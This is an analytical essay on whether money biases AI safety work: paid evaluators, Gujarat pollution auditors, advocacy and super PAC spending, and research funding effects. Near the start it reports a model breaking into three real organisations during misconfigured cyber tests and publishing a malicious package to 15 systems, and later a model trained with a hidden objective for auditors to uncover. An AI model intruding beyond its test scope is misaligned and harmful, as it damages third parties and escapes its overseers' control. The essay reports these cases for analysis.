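Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AI companies pay for this work, and investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint put $80 million into the firm in 2025.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The incidents went back to April. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Irregular was involved in the tests, which were meant to protect people but did some harm.

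Anthropic later halted outside cyber evaluations for several weeks, which shows that a testing firm can lose work when a test goes wrong. Both the tester and its client therefore have a reason to keep such accidents quiet. Anthropic disclosed these accidents, but only after OpenAI's much larger one had brought more scrutiny to how companies run their tests.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scores companies on their published safety practices, so it doesn't need their permission. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI rates 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic consistently ranks first, which invites suspicion because Jaan Tallinn has put money into both Anthropic and SaferAI.

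SaferAI's downgrades of Anthropic are evidence against favouritism, though the scores in the article (2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two downgrades rather than three. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic stayed in first place throughout, and a company can advertise first place even when its score is poor.

A more useful comparison is the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which also put Anthropic first in 2025. Tallinn co-founded that institute too, but its president, Max Tegmark, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement against the company. He had little reason to flatter Anthropic, so the company probably ranked first because it was less bad than its competitors.

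### Why a paying client may reward reassurance

Suppose an AI company pays a testing firm $2 million a year, and a harsh public report would have a 30% chance of costing the firm the next three years' work. Publishing that report would cost the firm $1.8 million on average. If a falsely reassuring report had a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $10 million in lost business, the average cost would be only $500,000. The firm would therefore have a financial incentive to publish the false report.

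The incentive to understate risks rather than exaggerate them depends on who will read the report. A company that will show it to regulators or customers would prefer that it list few flaws, while a company that buys a private test wants the tester to find flaws so it can fix them before anyone else finds them.

The best evidence that such pressure matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's pollution on three visits and reported to the regulator.

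The system had sensible rules on paper. Auditors needed certificates, which they could lose for false reports, and could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

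- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The best half received $1,050 per audit and the worst quarter $700.

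Under the old system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear compliant but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

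The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more truthfully when the plant was not their customer.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

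Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but every plant in the new system got them at the same time. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, but they cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one of which charges the companies it rates while the other charges investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose.

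### Which remedies would work for AI

A central fund is the easiest remedy to copy. AI companies could pay a levy into the fund, which would hire evaluators so that none depended on one company's fee. METR's donors already do something similar, but they can't give METR access to companies' systems. The fund would therefore need a law or contract that obliged companies to give its evaluators access.

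Random assignment is harder for AI because few organisations can test a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment. With only four or five evaluators, a company would soon get to know all of them, and might offer one a job or a research contract. Random assignment would still stop the company from dismissing an evaluator over a bad report.

Repeat checks would help with AI too. In the earlier example, raising the chance of exposing a false report from 5% to 20% raises the average cost of dishonesty from $500,000 to $2 million, slightly more than the cost of honesty. But evaluators don't agree on how to measure whether a model is deceptive, as engineers do on how to measure smoke. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions, and a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator might encourage both to use the same flawed test.

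Planting a fault in a model would avoid this problem, because whoever planted it would know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only talk to the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data.

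That result supports METR's demand for deeper access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. At OpenAI, the investigators could interview staff but couldn't run the main model or investigate its training.

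Better audits may achieve little unless somebody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and about one in ten plants in the experiment had lost a utility connection in the year before it began. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, cleaned up the most. An auditor under the White House accord could be just as honest, but the accord would give no regulator the power to punish a company that ignored the report.

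## Advocacy groups, paid messages and political spending

American officials would need a new law to punish an AI company that ignores its auditor, and Congress is more likely to pass one if voters are worried about AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, claimed that rich donors had paid to make voters worried. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that he blamed "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

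Coefficient Giving, the largest donor he had in mind, replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". This reply may answer the charge that Coefficient is alarmist, but it doesn't address whether its grants changed public opinion.

### Polls from before the campaigns and from other countries

Sacks's figures match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos had also asked the question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. At that time, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The gap between the two countries was 43 points before the large campaigns and 44 points after they began, and Americans had become slightly more positive. If propaganda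 had turned Americans against AI, they should have become less positive.

Pew's polls fit Sacks's view better, though the jump they show in Americans' concern about AI in 2023 came just as millions of people were first trying ChatGPT.

Concern about AI is also common in countries where American donors have campaigned much less. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the United States, and the shares in Brazil and Greece were almost as high. In South Korea, the share was only 16%. Italians may have picked up some of their worries from American news, but South Koreans can also read that news, so access to it alone doesn't explain the difference.

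Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) notes that Pew found the same level of concern about AI among Republicans and Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz is a leading Democratic donor, so one might expect a campaign funded by his fortune to worry Democrats more than Republicans.

The public also worries about different things from the donors. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Seismic also surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although advocates were talking about extinction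 more. Seismic's marketing experts have something to gain if people believe that other groups' messages are failing. Still, if donors had manufactured the public's fears about AI, those fears would presumably be about the risks the donors care about.

The same essay compares what it calls the world's largest AI safety protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition that more than 1,800 people signed against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is easier than marching, but local opposition to data centres clearly doesn't depend much on support from foundations.

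Sacks has a stronger case about officials and experts. The Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously and training people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. An official who hears the same warning from five advisers may not realise that the same funder paid for the programmes that trained them all.

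Some alarm among politicians spreads too quickly for grants alone to explain it. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). It is harder to tell why people share such warnings online. Model Republic analysed more than 10,000 social media posts, but even a sample that large can't show whether the people who posted them would have worried without a campaign.

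### Paid videos

Groups on both sides also pay people with large online audiences. The Center for AI Safety gives grants to creators, and a group part-funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly offered $5,000 for a single video. The physicist and popular YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that she had refused a sponsorship. Most creators who turn down such money probably never mention it, so viewers see the results of accepted offers.

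How much a payment distorts a video depends on the payment's terms. A creator who takes a grant and decides what to say herself may only be telling more people what she already believed. If she reads out the sponsor's talking points, the sponsor is paying to use her audience's trust in her. Many arrangements could fall in between, such as when the sponsor suggests a topic or asks to see a draft. A creator who hopes for a second payment also has a reason to please the sponsor, whatever the contract says.

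American disclosure rules do little to show viewers who paid for a message. The Federal Trade Commission expects people to disclose payment when they endorse a product, but a video warning that AI will kill everyone, or that China will win the AI race, may not promote a product. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has declined to make influencers disclose payment for political posts. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, but its standard label doesn't name the sponsor.

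### The Tarbell Center's grants to journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient helps fund, pays for individual articles about AI and the salaries of its newsroom fellows, who stay for up to two years. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article, reports that the grants average more than $7,600 per article and reach as much as $20,000. Tarbell has placed fellows at Bloomberg, NBC News, *The Guardian* and *Time*, among others.

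The grants are less generous than they sound if they pay for long investigations. For an article that takes eight weeks, $7,600 is $950 a week, whereas a creator who made a $5,000 video in two days would earn $2,500 a day.

Tarbell says its donors are not involved in the journalism. A panel of judges scores the applications, Tarbell's staff don't see articles before publication, and each article ends with a line naming Tarbell as a funder. But the staff decide when the judges disagree, and The Dossier says that Tarbell's website nudges applicants towards subjects such as companies' safety pledges and the dangerous capabilities of AI models.

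The Dossier argues that Tarbell doesn't need to edit anyone's copy, because it chooses which reporters to pay. This accurately describes a selection effect, which Tarbell's rules don't prevent because they stop a donor from changing a story but not from preferring some stories to others. The same is true of any foundation that pays for reporting on a single subject.

The article is less convincing about the motive. It links the grants to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, but it also criticizes Tarbell for encouraging stories about wrongdoing by AI companies, which would be unlikely to raise Anthropic's share price.

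The Dossier doesn't compare funded articles with unfunded ones, and no published study seems to do so. Comparing Tarbell-funded articles with ordinary coverage would prove little, since reporters who are already worried about AI are more likely to apply. A better study would compare reporters who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Readers who didn't know who had won could rate how alarming each reporter's articles were before and after the application. If only the winners' articles became more alarming, the money would be the likely reason. If neither group's articles changed, the grants would only have paid for more articles by people who already held those views, though that could still affect what the public reads.

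### The super PACs

Far more money went into the November 2026 elections. Most of it passed through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal rules in place of state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and that another $100 million came from people and funds tied to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group, although the company says the group is independent.

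Public First started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists Public First's aims as transparency rules for frontier AI companies, limits on exports of advanced chips, and letting states keep their own AI laws. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the group's non-profit arm. A new transparency rule would cost Anthropic something, but limits on chip exports would mainly hurt Chinese developers that compete with it.

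The third group, Innovation Council Action, was supposed to be the most partisan. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it in March 2026 with a plan to spend more than $100 million on candidates who favour deregulation, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had called concerns about AI safety and job losses "hoaxes" on web pages it later took down. The group doesn't disclose its donors. Sacks endorsed it less than five months after accusing a shadowy network of donors of paying for propaganda.

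| Group | Money raised | Spending on the midterms | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $125 million | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | More than $80 million by June | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |
| Innovation Council Action | Undisclosed | None on record by late June | – |

The results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that a search of federal and state records found no spending by Innovation Council Action almost three months after its launch. A spokesperson for the group said earlier reports about its spending were still accurate.

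All these sums are small next to the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the same elections.

### Where Anthropic's money went

Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026 and barred the group from spending it on candidates. Most observers expected the money to be spent that way, until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction. Anthropic attached the same condition to a second $20 million in July, and said both gifts were only for educating the public and promoting policies (Anthropic, 2026).

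The restriction matters less than it seems to because Anthropic's money can free up other donations for elections. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and needs $20 million for staff and educational work. If Anthropic covers those expenses, the group can spend all $40 million on elections instead of $20 million.

Public First's own accounts don't show whether this happened. Federal filings show that Public First Action gave about $24 million to its three super PACs (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Public First says it spent $63 million, which leaves about $39 million. That money may have paid for ads about issues rather than candidates, the kind of work Anthropic's $40 million was meant for.

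The donation is also weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Forty million dollars is less than 0.003% of the company's $1.5 trillion stock-market value, so a law that raised that value by even 0.01% would repay the donation almost four times over. Andreessen Horowitz could make a similar calculation about its own much larger donation and its shares in OpenAI.

Both networks make their money hard to trace. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation that found Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

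### What the advertisements said

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI, which suggests the networks weren't trying to manufacture fear of AI or calm about it. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised Donald Trump depending on which voters they were addressing.

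An advertisement about Trump can help elect someone who will remember who paid for it, and it may frighten other politicians who don't want to face several million dollars of hostile advertising. The crypto industry had used this approach in 2024. Such an advertisement can't persuade anyone that AI is dangerous or safe. Most of the money in these elections was therefore meant to influence lawmakers rather than public opinion, and it is poor evidence for Sacks's theory or for the reverse theory that the industry has bought public complacency.

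### The New York primary

The most expensive race was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future named him as its first target. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

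Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that he blamed AI "oligarchs". However, most of the AI money in the race supported him. By HR NEWS's figures, Public First's network spent about $13.2 million for him and Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against him.

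Lasher also had $10 million from a group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman. Including that money, Bores's opponents had about $18 million to his supporters' $13 million. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because he could present himself as the enemy of an unpopular industry. Nobody can tell from a single close race whether Bores would have won without the AI money.

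The effect on fundraising is easier to see. On 30 June Public First Action announced that it had raised $20 million in the previous ten days, which included the primary. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group's organisers attributed this to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favoured regulation. Meanwhile Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't donate again. For these donors, the harm to their reputations from fighting AI regulation seems to have outweighed whatever they expected to gain.

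### What the winners owe

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its 85% success rate, compared with Public First's 59%, doesn't show that its spending was more effective. If a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, about 38 will win even if its money makes no difference.

The more difficult races went less well. Two committees connected to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Both men had supported regulation before the election, so Public First was helping existing allies rather than changing anyone's mind.

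Some of the winning candidates backed by Leading the Future have already disappointed it. NDTV Profit reports that the group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The group's advertisement for Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had praised him for opposing MAGA. After winning, he said that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal safeguards.

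But a donor who opposes regulation doesn't need many loyal allies in Congress. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, so 41 senators can block one. Supporters of a strict law have to win over the House, 60 senators and usually the president. The same number of grateful politicians is therefore more useful to Leading the Future than to Public First.

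Politicians can also benefit from distrust of AI companies without taking money from either network. Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both defeated Republican incumbents after campaigning on unease about data centres. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, which gives candidates a reason to sound worried about AI whatever they privately think. But Democrats generally did well that year, so it is hard to say how many votes the issue won.

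### Whether alarm pays for advocacy groups

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it had run out of money, which suggests that alarm does not reliably attract funding. The group spoke openly about catastrophe when many others preferred milder language, and it lobbied Congress for some of the strictest laws anyone had proposed, including licences for AI developers and emergency powers for the government. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years.

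The center's staff argued that funders preferred research to advocacy. Its executive director estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and another employee estimated that direct advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year. The funding estimate was a rough guess, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish all their grants. Advocates also have an interest in persuading funders to pay for advocacy.

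The staff admitted that the center had hired too quickly, that some employees didn't suit their jobs, and that two founding members had left early after disagreements about strategy. Funders may have rejected the center for these reasons rather than because of its message.

Funders also had legitimate reasons to be wary of advocacy. A useless research project usually wastes only the grant, while clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or produce a bad law that is hard to repeal. American tax law also discourages funding advocacy, because donors can't deduct gifts to the type of non-profit that mainly lobbies, and many foundations can't give to such groups at all.

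The center's closure is good evidence that the most frightening message does not raise the most money, at least from professional grantmakers. Public First Action has raised four times the estimated yearly budget for all direct advocacy while campaigning for what Anthropic calls "sensible AI safeguards". Its best ten days of fundraising came when a rival was attacking its candidate. Having an unpopular, wealthy opponent may help an advocacy group raise more money than predicting extinction does.

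### OpenAI's subpoenas

Criticising an AI company can also lead to legal costs. NBC News reported that in 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena covered his private messages about SB 53, the California law that Encode had helped to promote.

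OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. That is a reasonable question for a company whose rival is suing it and may be paying its critics, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a lawyer's messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

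Even a subpoena that a group expects to defeat costs money. If lawyers charge $50,000 to deal with one, a non-profit with an annual budget of $500,000 spends a tenth of it, while the cost to OpenAI would be negligible. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog that also received a subpoena, said his group then had trouble getting insurance.

Groups that kept criticising OpenAI after this gave better evidence of sincerity than they had before criticism carried this risk. The evidence isn't perfect, because the publicity may have brought them sympathy and donations. A non-profit that read about what happened to Calvin and decided to say nothing about OpenAI would have left no record.

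## Whether researchers' findings and opinions follow their funding

The influence of funding is easier to study in research than in advocacy, because researchers publish their conclusions and often have to disclose who paid for the work, while a non-profit that stops criticising a company leaves little evidence. Medical researchers have disclosed their funding for long enough that others can compare thousands of studies by funder.

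Lundh and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of sponsored studies would. A statistical link between who pays for research and what it concludes is called a funding effect.

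By the usual checks, the sponsored studies were at least as careful as the others. They assigned patients to treatments at random about as well, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks miss whatever produces the effect. A company can compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's, measure the outcome on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so some of the effect arises in the writing.

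Companies fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, but that can't fully explain why sponsored trials favor the sponsor's drug. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another, most of them sponsored by a manufacturer. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored trials, which led to contradictory results like the three in the title.

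### What tobacco companies bought

Unlike most drug companies, which want their products to work, tobacco companies funded research knowing that their products killed people. In January 1954, a few weeks after their chief executives met to discuss new evidence on cancer, they announced a research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

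In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it isn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference, which is far larger than any in the Cochrane review.

Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees and reported in 1991 that the great majority of those who answered thought smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases. This suggests that the money hadn't changed what they believed. Many of the grantees worked on basic biology that had little to do with cigarettes. The companies could point to the respectable research they supported and say that scientists were still looking into the matter, without any grantee having to say anything false. Asking AI safety researchers whether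 a grant has changed their minds could therefore miss the most important effects.

### Technology companies and universities

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla drew the comparison with tobacco in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). They looked up the careers of computer science professors at a few leading universities and found that a large majority had at some point taken money from or worked for a big technology company. This measures exposure, counting even a company fellowship that a professor held as a student 15 years ago, and doesn't show that anyone's conclusions changed. It is also out of date, since companies now do much of the leading research themselves. Chesterman and Loy point out in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to work done inside Google DeepMind.

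*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how company money might affect results through "industrial selection", in which a company looks for independent scientists whose methods already suit it, pays them and leaves them alone. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a product harms its users. Half use a method that tends to find harm, half use one that tends not to, and each publishes one paper a year. The company then gives grants to 20 researchers whose method tends not to find harm, and each can now publish three papers a year. The share of papers that find no harm rises from 50% to 64%, although every researcher is honest and none has changed methods. If universities promote people who publish a lot, the share will keep rising.

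A donor who fears AI could have exactly the same effect by paying for the methods that tend to find danger.

The threshold researchers choose for statistical significance can also affect what they report. In one study of whether Facebook was good for people's well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration studied people who stopped using Facebook before the 2020 election and found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. Chance alone would produce that result 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after correcting for the number of things the researchers had tested. They reported no significant effect, although the corrected figure would have met the well-being study's 10% threshold.

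Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat this difference in standards as a sign of bias, and it does look bad. But correcting for multiple tests was good practice, because a researcher who runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect one false positive even if there are no real effects. The fault was the lenient standard for benefits. The two studies also had different authors, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone at Meta chose both standards to suit the company.

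Companies can also avoid research that might reveal harm. Four Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Comparing published papers can't detect this kind of influence, because the research was never done.

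### Five undisclosed affiliations

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), five of them had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and World Labs. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the affiliations.

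This was a clear failure of disclosure in an article meant for policymakers. It is much weaker evidence that the money shaped the argument, because twelve other people signed the same text and Casper and colleagues report no such ties for them. Casper and colleagues also ask the reader to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. All three sound alike in asking for better evidence before the government acts, but someone with a sensible objection to a premature law would ask for that too.

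The critics have interests of their own. David Krueger, one of the three, now runs Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. But their main argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They argue that companies hold most of the evidence about AI's dangers, so a government that waits for evidence before requiring companies to disclose theirs may wait a long time.

### What companies study and what they leave out

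If commercial incentives affect AI safety research, one would expect companies to avoid topics that could embarrass them. To test this, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. A paper with two OpenAI authors and two from elsewhere counted as half a paper for OpenAI, which left 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

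The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with harm in everyday use. Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched. Dividing each count by the group's output shows a pattern that the totals don't.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
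| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies published relatively little on misinformation, which mostly hurts people other than their customers, and proportionally twice as much as universities on the errors that make customers stop paying. This is roughly what we would expect if commercial incentives shaped their research. But companies and universities devoted nearly the same share to persuasion and addiction, where companies might have a lot to hide, and companies devoted a larger part of their research to safety overall (16%, against 12% at universities).

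Some of the gaps may come from the method. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out system cards, the long reports that companies publish alongside new models, which often include tests of persuasion. They attribute the gaps both to commercial motives and to an "ideology" of existential risk that draws researchers towards the model itself and away from how people use it, but either cause would produce the same counts.

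The same question applies to their own work, which the Omidyar Network and two other foundations paid for. Omidyar has long supported efforts to restrain large technology companies, so it might welcome a study that finds those companies neglecting the public. Readers can check the counts themselves, which protects against bias better than knowing who funded the study.

### How to test whether safety grants change conclusions

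None of this shows whether AI safety money makes its recipients more worried. As with Tarbell's grants to journalists, the best test would compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one. Researchers should also ask applicants privately for their estimate of the risk, because people might change what they say in public without changing what they think.

A study comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it would have to be large, because estimates of existential risk vary widely. In one recent survey of people in the field, the standard deviation was about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 360 winners and 360 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Asking everyone both before and after the funding decision would reduce this to about 130 in each group, if the two sets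 of answers had a correlation of 0.8. No single funder is likely to have that many close decisions, so several would have to share their records, including the names of people they turned down.

The collapse of FTX offers an easier test. In November 2022, researchers with grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund lost their funding for reasons that had nothing to do with their work. If the money had been keeping them worried about AI, their concern should have fallen relative to that of researchers funded by Open Philanthropy. The comparison group matters because ChatGPT came out the same month and probably changed everyone's views. However, many who lost their grants hoped to get new ones from the remaining safety funders, so they still had some financial incentive to stay worried.

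A harder problem is that either study would start too late. Someone who won a summer fellowship at 20 and met only people worried about AI there would enter the data at 27 as an applicant who was already worried.

### The survey of 1,580 AI researchers

Another approach is to ask people who mostly don't depend on AI safety funding. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round, which Grace's team ran in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026, so the answers don't reflect later developments in AI.

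In the survey, researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean estimate among the 1,489 people who answered was 18% and the median was 10%, according to the Czech news site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Alexander writes that over half put the chance at 10% or more and that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

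Even if a quarter of the respondents worked for companies, and all of them answered at least 10% to promote their product, more than a third of the academics would still have to give an answer that high to bring the total above half. Commercial hype therefore can't plausibly account for the total.

The low response rate is a more serious objection. Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, compared with 15% in 2023 according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. If non-respondents were on average half as worried as respondents, the true mean would be about 10% instead of 18%. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups had responded at similar rates. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement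 of that round objected that some differences were sizeable, with academics about 1.5 times as likely to answer as people in industry. Neither comparison measures how worried the non-respondents were.

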